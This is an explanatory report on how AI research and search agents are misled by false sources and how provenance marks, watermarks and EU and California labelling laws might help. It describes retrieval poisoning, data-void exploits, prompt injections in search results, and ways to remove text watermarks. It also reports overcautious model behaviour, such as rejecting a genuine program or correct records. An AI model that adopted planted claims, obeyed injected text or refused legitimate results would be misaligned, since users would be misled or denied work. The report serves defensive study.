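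That is a reasonable way to treat a track record if the record is real. The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%. A source described as reliable changed Sonnet's answer 98% of the time and Opus's 27%, and Opus resisted even when the source was right. Instructions meant to stop models from deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources. Developers who want an agent to ignore false labels therefore have to check that it still responds to accurate ones.

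### When the label is false

The sources in Shapira and colleagues' questions were invented, yet attributing the wrong answer to an expert or a textbook changed far more answers than attributing it to the user did. A forger can copy any label typed into a page, and a false label can work as well as a true one unless the agent checks it against something outside the page.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested false labels directly. Human and AI judges compared passages by how well they matched a literary style, sometimes with the labels "AI-generated" and "human-written" swapped. Both groups' choices shifted with the labels, and two repeat experiments with different wording found the same pattern. Like Content Credentials, the labels described how the content was made, but they were unsigned and the task was a matter of taste.

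False authority also works on research agents, which search many times and write long reports. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote false documents for 100 research tasks and attributed them to invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. They tested two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. This table gives the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion:

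| Apparent source of the false documents | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-authority institution, research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution, research paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution, research paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High-authority institution, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High-authority institution, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High-authority institution, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

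Gemini's drop from 54% to 8% suggests that it discounts weak institutions heavily. But more than half of the reports still included the false conclusion when it came from an invented institution with an impressive name. The researchers wrote a separate document for each institution and format, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap. They also gave Gemini the documents as local files, which it may treat differently from pages it finds on the web.

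Five models with web search had correctly classified all of these documents as misleading when asked to check each one alone. The research agents evidently didn't apply that ability while gathering material for a report. In the open-source systems, adoption of the false material averaged 40.5% when it arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A source check made only at the first search would miss material that arrives later.

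*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar gap with statistics. Six models criticised a claim when they reviewed it alone, but when it appeared among four sources, impossible statistics made its source almost as influential as valid statistics did. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more prestigious sources, up to the World Health Organization, moved four models toward clearly false claims but further away from claims worded in absolute terms.

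Some agents resist forged authority much better than others. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced real search results with pages that promoted a particular product or service, then counted how often the agent recommended it:

| Attack | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
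|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Three fake pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 0% | 72.7% |
| A fake institution, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 0% | 65.9% |

More separate sources raised the success rate. Repeating one source didn't, although it did in Schuster and colleagues' tests. The agents could see web addresses and search again, which may have helped them discount exact copies. They were much worse at noticing that differently worded pages might have a common author. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance also had a drawback. In a separate test of software recommendations, it rejected the genuine agent program OpenClaw in eight of ten cases with no attack.

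A warning label may cause the same kind of overcaution. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and supplied a record containing a code. Some records had extra fields, including one that marked the record "unchecked". When the code was wrong, the model used it in 14 of 24 trials without the extra fields and 15 of 24 with them. When the code was right, the extra fields cut correct answers from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. The samples are very small, and Bronder changed ten fields at once, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop.

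In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool that looked up the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and got every answer right. Other parts of the setup had changed too, so the two runs aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is encouraging for signatures, because a validator is also a tool that an agent can call. A developer could let the agent check a photograph's manifest itself instead of showing it a label that someone else typed.

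### Weighing sources before the model reads them

Another approach is to use reliability scores in the retrieval program, so that the model has fewer bad pages to judge. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each page's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. If a promotional page scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.5 for reliability, and a health agency's page scores 0.7 and 0.9, the products are 0.45 and 0.63, so the agency's page moves ahead.

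On 120 health documents, this multiplication raised precision in the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72 (from an average of 2.4 suitable documents to 3.6). The collection was small, and its metadata identified the unreliable sources. The multiplication would also help a forger who published on a well-rated domain.

A program can also use the scores after reading the pages, by adding up the weights of the sources that give each answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) calls this weighted majority voting. If every source has the same weight, it is an ordinary majority vote. Suppose an agent finds five pages on whether a weedkiller is safe for dogs. Three new sites, each rated 0.2, say it is. Two established sites, rated 0.9 and 0.8, correctly say it isn't.

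| Sites behind the false claim | Weight for the false claim | Weight for the true claim | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Three new sites | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | True claim |
| One new site and two pages on reputable domains | 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.0 | 1.7 | False claim |
| Nine new sites | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.7 | False claim |

In the second row, the manufacturer has placed two of its three pages on domains rated 0.9, perhaps by buying expired domains or paying for sponsored articles. In the third row, it has registered more sites of its own instead of using highly rated domains. An operator the size of the Pravda network could do this easily.

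Counting pages with a common origin as one source would fix the third row, because the nine copies together would then weigh only 0.2. It wouldn't fix the second row if the pages looked independent. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimating the scores also usually takes a lot of work by human fact-checkers.

### How ReliabilityRAG selects a consistent set

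*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) that looks for contradictions among the retrieved pages. The method uses the search engine's ranking as its measure of reliability, on the theory that attackers find it harder to reach the top positions. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, made little use of rank. Moving false documents from the front of the results to the back lowered adoption only from 66.2% to 64.5%.

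ReliabilityRAG works in five steps:

1. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, such as the top ten.
2. The model answers the user's question once from each page alone. The program discards pages that lead to "I don't know".
3. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. If it is at least 0.5, the program links the two pages in a graph.
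4. The program finds the largest set of pages with no links between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked pages.
5. The model writes its final answer from that set.

Suppose that after a flood, pages 1 and 3 say the high street is closed, and pages 2 and 4 say it is open. The program breaks the tie by choosing pages 1 and 3, because page 1 ranks highest. If a fifth page says the street is open, the program chooses pages 2, 4 and 5, however low they rank.

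The basic method therefore favours reliable sources less than its name suggests, because it chooses the claim that the most pages support and uses reliability only to break ties. In all three rows of the weedkiller example, more pages support the false claim, so the method would choose it.

Shen and colleagues also designed a version that uses numerical weights. It draws many small samples of pages, in which more reliable pages are more likely to appear. It generates an answer from each sample and looks for a consistent set of answers. With the weights in the first row, a random draw picks an established site 74% of the time (1.7/2.3), and a sample of two pages contains only established sites about 55% of the time. With the weights in the second row, that share of samples falls to about 21%. This version makes better use of the ratings, but it is just as vulnerable to false pages on a reputable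 domain.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the basic method is very likely to exclude every malicious page. Let *k* be the number of retrieved pages and *m* the number of honest ones. The attacker may control at most a fifth of the pages. The model that detects contradictions may make two kinds of error, with these limits:

- it wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest pages with probability at most ε₁, where ε₁ < μ/*m*;
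- it misses a contradiction between an honest page and a malicious one with probability at most ε₂, where ε₂ < ((1 − μ)*m* − 1) / ((1 + δ)*em*).

Here *e* is about 2.718, μ is a small constant below ½, and δ is a small constant below 1. If these conditions hold and *k* is large enough, the chance that a malicious page gets into the chosen set shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. If the detector never makes a mistake and honest pages are a majority, the method keeps all the honest pages and no others.

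The first limit is hard to meet. With eight honest pages, ε₁ has to be below 0.5/8, or 6.25%, even with the most generous choice of μ. With 16 honest pages, it has to be below about 3.1%. More pages strengthen the guarantee but require a more accurate detector. Shen and colleagues' detector was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those figures cover all kinds of error, so they don't give ε₁ directly, but they leave doubt about whether the condition holds in practice.

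The proof also assumes that honest pages agree with one another and contradict the malicious ones. This assumption is reasonable when an attacker wants an agent to name the wrong product and several good pages name the right one. It fails in a data void, where the planted pages may be the only ones. A page that repeats the correct answer and adds a false detail might not contradict the honest pages either.

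Where the assumptions roughly held, the method worked well. Shen and colleagues retrieved ten pages for each question, planted a prompt injection in one of them and tested three small models. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, scored out of 100 by another model:

| Test | Method | No attack | Attack in the top page | Attack in the tenth page |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current-events questions | Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 64 |
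| Current-events questions | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| General questions | Ordinary retrieval | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41 |
| General questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Writing biographies | Ordinary retrieval | 81 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Writing biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

The method barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. The trends were similar when attackers planted false facts instead of instructions. The method requires more computing, since ten pages need ten separate answers and 45 comparisons before the model can write its reply. The sampling version remained fairly robust when attackers controlled as many as 40% of 50 retrieved pages, but the researchers had first removed irrelevant pages and confined the attacks to the lowest-ranked ones.

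### What AI companies disclose

Some AI companies use provenance technology on their own output. OpenAI attaches C2PA manifests and watermarks to supported images from its models and offers a service for checking them, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026). Google puts its SynthID watermark in images from its Nano Banana models. These marks help other people recognise AI-generated pictures, but they don't show whether ChatGPT or Gemini reads the manifest of a photograph it finds while researching an answer.

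Knowing which indexes and crawlers supply web pages to a company's agents doesn't show how the agents weigh those pages. Microsoft goes further by calling for an index that records contradictions between sources, much like the graph in ReliabilityRAG, but such an index wouldn't by itself involve checking signatures.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, examined which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for difficult research questions. They checked whether each page had visible provenance, such as a named author or organisation, a contact page and a publication date. After they accounted for 14 other features, pages with these details had 12% lower odds of being retrieved. Their odds of being cited were 9% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Accurate technical terms and statistics, by contrast, each more than doubled the odds of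 retrieval.

This doesn't prove that provenance details make ChatGPT less likely to use a page, because pages that have them may differ in other ways. But it is no evidence that adding them helps publishers. Guerra and colleagues also published 56 pages of invented claims on topics with little or no other coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The pages appeared in 31% of answers, and only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning.

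None of these experiments gave a model a real C2PA manifest, so they can't show how an agent would respond to one. An outsider could test this by putting the same photograph on three otherwise identical pages, one with a valid manifest, one with a broken manifest and one with no manifest, and asking each company's agent what the picture shows and where it came from. The server's logs would record whether the agent downloaded the original image file, which it has to do before it can check for a manifest.

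## Labelling laws in the European Union and California

Few publishers and camera makers voluntarily add provenance records to their work, but since August 2026 the EU and California have required AI companies to mark what their systems produce. These marks could soon be common on the web, but they show only that AI helped make something, not whether it is accurate.

### What Article 50 requires

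Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the marks. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest.

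If the newspaper covering the flood asks a chatbot to draft an article, the chatbot's provider must mark the draft. The newspaper must label the published article unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the review must include checking the facts, so a spell-check or cursory approval isn't enough. The newspaper should also publish contact details for whoever is responsible. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor approves the article.

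The exception waives only the requirement for a visible label. The text may still contain the chatbot's hidden mark, so a detector can flag a carefully edited article as AI-generated.

Providers must mark summaries and substantial rewrites, but not translations or light edits such as grammar corrections and minor cropping. The guidelines also exclude source code, very short outputs such as image captions, and messages that pass only between machines. This last exclusion covers only output that people never see. A site that generates pages only for AI agents might try to use it, but an agent may quote the page to its user.

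Advertisements and product descriptions don't usually need a visible label unless they make claims about matters like health or consumer safety. A machine-written comparison that calls a weedkiller safe for dogs would probably need one. The manufacturer could avoid the label by having a knowledgeable employee check the facts and taking responsibility for the text.

Social networks and search engines that only distribute other people's AI content aren't deployers. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks that identify AI content, but Article 50 of the AI Act doesn't require it. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

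### Deadlines and fines

Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had been adopted that July and gave providers of systems already on the EU market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The extension applied only to those marks, so deployers have had to label deepfakes and public-interest text since August.

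So older chatbots and image generators now have to mark their output too. Their earlier output can stay on the web unmarked, which is one reason an agent can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a person wrote a page.

The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000.

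### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't specify how to mark content. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practical measures, drawing on comments from companies, researchers, civil society and governments. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, later judged it adequate. Companies that follow it therefore have a simpler way to show that they comply with the law.

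The code's main method for providers combines signed metadata, which records whether AI generated or changed the content, with an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC points out that it is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. Keeping fingerprints or logs of their output is optional for providers.

According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), no single marking technique meets all the legal requirements, so the code requires at least two layers of marking where necessary. Article 50 requires solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

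Signatories also agree to keep the metadata marks they recognise when a user uploads marked content for editing, and to forbid users from deliberately removing marks. They must offer free detection, through their own tool or a public standard that others can build on.

A fact-checker with a suspicious picture currently has to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example by routing each query to the right detector or by adding a public signpost to the content. This would help agents a great deal, because an agent may read dozens of pages to answer one question and can't send each page to every AI company.

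Copying text usually removes its metadata, so labelling text depends mostly on the watermark. The code's glossary excludes text shorter than 200 tokens, according to the United Nations University. That is about 150 English words, so a passage from a search service may be too short to test.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had declined to sign a separate EU code for general-purpose models in 2025, according to PPC Land. The section for deployers had 219 signatories, including several news publishers, such as Lithuania's Delfi and 15min.

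The list doesn't include xAI, Amazon, Apple or Midjourney, or the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, which release models that anyone can download. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused to sign. A company can comply with Article 50 without signing, but it must show regulators that its own method is good enough.

### How Claude's text watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally uses a random number to choose among them. For example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". The watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. It adds no hidden characters, so it avoids the Unicode problem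 with C2PA's invisible manifests.

A simplified version of SynthID-Text works like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities. They may be the same word.
2. A program uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If they tie, the program picks one at random.
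4. Later, a detector with the same key recomputes the scores and counts the 1s.

About half the words in unmarked text score 1 by chance. Marked text has more, because whenever the two candidates are different words, the chance that at least one scores 1 is three-quarters. Let *d* be the share of positions where the candidates differ and *n* the number of words. The expected share of 1s is then ½ + *d*/4. The strength of the signal, measured in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, is:

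*z* = *d*√*n* / 2

This table uses invented values of *d* for two kinds of text:

| Length | Varied prose (*d* = 0.5) | Strictly factual text (*d* = 0.1) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 words | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 words | 5 | 1 |
| 1,600 words | 10 | 2 |

Unmarked text would score 2.5 or more by chance about once in 160 tries, which is too often for a detector that checks millions of pages. It would score 5 or more about once in 3.5 million tries. Google DeepMind's full method runs many rounds of this contest for each word, so real watermarks are stronger than the table shows, but they are weaker in short passages and in text where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. Once the model has written "Principia", only one next word is right, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Computer code also usually carries a weaker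 watermark than ordinary prose.

Editing weakens the signal quickly because changing a word also changes the scores of the words just after it. Anthropic doesn't specify how many preceding words affect each score. If the number is four, a word keeps its original score only when it and the four words before it are unchanged. Replacing 10% of the words at random would then leave 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores intact, and the detector would need nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence. Replacing 30% would leave only 17% intact. Real edits are usually clustered, so they change fewer scores.

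Adobe Experience League describes research by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that found the same pattern in a similar watermark. The watermark could survive paraphrasing by people or machines, but detectors sometimes needed much more text to find it. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite will remove its watermark. A manipulator could produce such a rewrite by passing Claude's text through a model that doesn't watermark its output.

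Some critics complained that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its own tests and cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which Gemini users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

### What the detector can tell an agent

A positive result means Claude probably helped produce the text at some point. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude may only have summarised or translated another person's work, and someone may have changed the text since. The detector can't recognise another company's watermark because it doesn't have that company's key.

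By early December 2026, Anthropic had added text watermarks to many of its older models as well as its new ones. On six of the older models, the watermark may fail if a developer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

Anthropic offers a free tool that checks files for its Content Credentials, but its text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers can apply to use it, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. An agent from another developer therefore can't routinely test the pages it reads for the watermark. One reason to limit access is that a manipulator who could query the detector freely could keep rewording a page until the watermark disappeared.

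### California's rules for platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024. It covers AI-generated images, video and audio but not text. AB 853, which became law in October 2025, postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and extended it to platforms, sites that host AI models, and camera makers:

| From | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users | Add hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool |
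| 1 January 2027 | Social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect provenance data in standard formats, show it to users and not knowingly remove it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer generative AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Let users record the device and time in each file, and switch this on by default in new products |

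The fine is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. This is a small fine for a large platform unless officials count each file as a separate violation.

The platform rule goes further than Article 50, under which platforms are only encouraged to act. It also addresses the main reason files lose their manifests. From January, large social networks must tell users whether a picture's provenance data shows that AI or a camera made it. They must also let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or in a downloaded copy. An agent that finds the flood photograph on the network could use the same link or download.

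The rule has two weaknesses for agents. Platforms have to preserve the data only where technically feasible, and compressing a file would still break its match with the manifest. The rule also covers what users can see and inspect, so a search service that sends an agent plain text might not pass on any of the data.

The camera rule could eventually matter more. If most phones recorded provenance data by default and platforms preserved it, a supposed eyewitness photograph without provenance data would become more suspicious. This will take years, because the rule applies only to devices that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from 2028, and people keep their phones for a long time.

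### Poor fit with manipulated sources

Marks are most useful when AI creates the deception. If a seller uses a mainstream image generator to make a bare lawn look green, the picture should carry signed metadata and a watermark. An agent that downloads the file and finds either one can warn the shopper. Marks could also help search companies find networks of sites filled with chatbot text, and help AI developers filter such text out of training data. This filtering addresses feedback loops in training, which *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) links to poor attribution.

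Much of the material that misleads agents can be made without AI. People can write false articles, stage videos and miscaption genuine photographs, and none of these would carry a mark. A prompt injection can be a single sentence, which is too short for a text watermark even if a chatbot wrote it.

The Pravda network may use AI to translate the articles it copies. The Commission's guidelines exempt translations from carrying hidden marks, but suggest that deployers should label unreviewed AI translations of public-interest news. Article 50 can apply to operators outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to read their pages, so the network may already be breaking the labelling rule. But TigerWeb kept publishing after the EU sanctioned it, so the threat of another penalty is unlikely to change much.

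Operators who want AI text without marks can use open models. The guidelines require anyone who releases a complete open-source AI system to make sure it marks its output, but this doesn't apply to someone who publishes only a model. The human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for such models while the EU was drafting its code. Even with stronger requirements, a person who runs a model on their own computer controls the program that chooses each word and can switch the watermark off. California's rule for hosting sites may make unmarked image generators harder to find, but it doesn't cover text or affect copies that people have already downloaded.

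A mark could become weak evidence that a page is honest, as honest publishers use mainstream AI tools and manipulators avoid them. In an invented example where 30% of honest pages and 10% of manipulated pages carry a mark, finding one would cut the odds of manipulation to a third of what they were, so an agent would be wrong to distrust a page for having one.

### Exposing sources

WITNESS supports transparency rules for AI but worries that the tools used to implement them could reveal people's identities. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* retells one of the group's fictional examples. In it, a documentary filmmaker's editing software adds her name to every file she exports because she never found the setting to turn this off. When she tries to send footage of a labour dispute anonymously to a press freedom organisation, the file still includes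 her name.

Removing names doesn't always prevent identification. In another example, a human rights organisation strips identifying details from war footage but leaves the signature of the software it used. It signs its other videos with the same software under its own name. Few groups in the region use that software, so a hostile government can work out who filmed the footage.

A validator that contacts an outside server to check a picture may also reveal who looked at it, when and from where. Running the check on the agent developer's servers would hide the reader's address from that outside server, though the developer might still keep a record.

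C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, which Kaye and Dixon (2025) wrote for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. Under the C2PA standard, developers should make participation optional, but a particular product may still require it.

The laws don't require anyone's name. Article 50 concerns how the content was made, and the Commission advises providers not to process information about the creator when they mark content. California's platform rule covers only data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. WITNESS had complained that a draft of the EU code addressed privacy for other marking methods but not for signed metadata. The final version tells signatories who add further details to the metadata to leave out privacy-sensitive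 information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

These address the filmmaker's case well if software companies follow them, but they don't help the human rights organisation, because the name of a program isn't in itself personal information. Software makers could reduce the organisation's risk by letting users remove the program's signature before sharing a file. Platforms and agents would then have to accept that an unsigned video may come from someone with a good reason to hide.

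### Stigma

Techdirt has also argued that a simple "AI was used" result puts legitimate uses, such as those by people writing in a second language and some disabled people, in the same category as bad ones. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks AI to make the prose sound natural. The AI may choose every final word, and an employer who finds the watermark could conclude that the analyst didn't do the work. CREATe, a British research centre, reports that small businesses and fiction writers have similar fears about their reputations.

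Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words for a strong watermark, and that a positive result doesn't show who wrote the text. This helps people who ask only for corrections, but not the analyst or someone who has Claude translate an article they wrote in Ukrainian. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the English version carries a full watermark even though the Commission's guidelines don't require one.

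Agents could make the stigma worse by applying it automatically to every page they read. A small newsroom that translates its reporting into English might lose its place in AI answers to a propaganda site whose staff write good English. An agent can avoid this by using marks only to assess how content was made, such as whether a photograph is real, and judging the claims on other evidence.

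## How HTTPS, email authentication and fact-check markup fared

Neither the EU's law nor California's requires news publishers to sign their own articles and photographs, so publishers will do it only if they benefit. Three earlier standards needed a similar effort from site owners. HTTPS encrypts web pages on their way to the reader. SPF, DKIM and DMARC let a mail provider check which domain sent an email. ClaimReview labels fact-checks so that search engines can recognise them. HTTPS is now close to universal, email authentication spread fastest when large organisations demanded it, and ClaimReview lost its most important user in 2025.

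### HTTPS

When a browser opens an HTTPS page, it checks a certificate showing that the server controls the domain, then encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read or alter the page. Site owners once paid up to hundreds of dollars a year for a certificate, and uptake was slow, according to Mozilla's *Internet Health Report*. Google began giving HTTPS sites a small ranking advantage in 2014, which KeyCDN's *Let's Encrypt Leaves Beta* listed among the reasons to switch. In 2015, most page loads were still unencrypted.

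Let's Encrypt, a non-profit backed by Google, Mozilla and others, launched in December 2015 and issued free certificates. Its ACME protocol lets a server prove it controls a domain and get a certificate without human help. Hosting companies could therefore switch on encryption for all their customers at once. WordPress.com did so in April 2016 and stopped serving unencrypted pages. In January 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people when an unencrypted page asked for sensitive information such as a password.

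Firefox's usage data gives the share of page loads over HTTPS at each stage. The figures come from Online Tech Tips (2018) for the first and last rows, Linux Today's *Let's Encrypt* for the second and Threatpost for the third:

| Date | Page loads over HTTPS | Stage |
|---|---:|---|
| About September 2015 | 38% | Ranking advantage only |
| August 2016 | 45.5% | Eight months after the launch of free certificates |
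| January 2017 | About 50% | Browser warnings begin |
| September 2018 | 75% | Some 20 months of warnings |

The HTTPS share of page loads rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month before the warnings and 1.3 points a month after them. The warnings probably helped, but free certificates were spreading over the same period, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Let's Encrypt, quoted in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*, puts ease of use first and also credits browsers, which had begun to require HTTPS for more features. Because the data counts page loads, as Mozilla's *SSL Ratios* explains, one very popular site can affect the share more than thousands of small ones.

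Automation made the certificates cheap to supply. In 2020 Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites on a budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. It now supplies 60.5% of all websites and 63.9% of those whose certificate issuer is known, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority*. Together, these figures imply that about 95% of websites have a certificate.

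### Email authentication

Anyone can type a false sender address into an email. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains the gaps in both. SPF checks a technical return address that most readers never see. If a message has no DKIM signature, the mail provider can't tell whether it is forged or the sender just doesn't sign.

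DMARC requires the domain in the visible sender address to match one that passed an SPF or DKIM check. It also lets the domain's owner publish a policy for messages that fail: deliver them anyway ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

SPF appeared as an experimental standard in 2006, and DMARC followed in 2015 (*Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, 2023). *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that in 2017, 53.8% of popular domains with mail servers had SPF and only 5.4% had DMARC. Big senders had adopted email authentication much sooner. Google announced in December 2013 that 91.4% of the genuine mail reaching Gmail users came from senders with SPF or DKIM (Khedekar, *Google says it's getting the better of spam and phishing mails*, 2013).

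Administrators interviewed for *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) saw the value of these checks but had practical reasons to delay. Forwarding a message breaks SPF, because the forwarder's server isn't on the sender's approved list. A mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. One administrator said such fragile signatures were a lower priority to deploy. Publishers face much the same problem when social platforms compress their signed photographs.

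Adoption was faster when it was mandatory. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three measures within a year and to move to the "reject" policy. DMARC use among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

Mail providers then began requiring senders to authenticate their messages. Google required some form of authentication from 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75%, according to its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users. These senders had to set up SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy, with the rules phased in from February 2024. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in May 2025, and Gmail stepped up its rejections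 that November, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

Google reported 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% reduction, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The number of domains with DMARC also jumped. EasyDMARC (2026) examined 1.8 million leading domains, and DMARC Report gives the counts:

| Year | Domains with a valid DMARC record | Share of the 1.8 million |
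|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 523,921 | 29% |
| 2025 | 858,782 | 48% |
| Early 2026 | 937,931 | 52% |

About half of the top million domains have adopted DMARC, according to independent research as well as EasyDMARC and Valimail, which sell DMARC services. Adoption is lower among obscure domains. DMARCguard cites a count of 73.3 million domains in which only 14.9% had a DMARC record.

Many senders did the minimum that Google and Yahoo accept, which is a DMARC policy of "none", meaning that mail providers need do nothing about forgeries. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* reports that in July 2026, only 46.9% of the top million domains with DMARC records had a policy of quarantining or rejecting every failing message, slightly less than a month earlier. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contained only the version number and "none". If a search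 company one day rewards any page that carries a signature, publishers will probably add whichever qualifying signature takes the least effort.

### ClaimReview

ClaimReview is a short piece of code that fact-checkers add to an article so that search engines can identify the claim it examines and the verdict. Fact-checkers and technology companies developed it in 2015, and Google began showing the verdicts in search results worldwide in April 2017, according to Search Engine Roundtable. In 2019 Google said these fact-checks appeared more than 11 million times a day. In the first half of 2024, people in the EU saw them 120 million times.

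Fact-checkers kept adding the markup throughout this period, tagging about 40,500 articles in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, according to *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025). The tags still covered only a fraction of the false claims in circulation. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) tested 1,000 false claims in Google's fact-check search tool, and 842 returned no results.

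On 12 June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview and six other kinds of markup, including those for vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It said sites didn't use these types much and the displays no longer gave users significant extra value. According to Poynter (2025), a spokesperson called the change a "minor cleanup" with no effect on rankings or traffic to the pages. Google published no data that would let outsiders check this.

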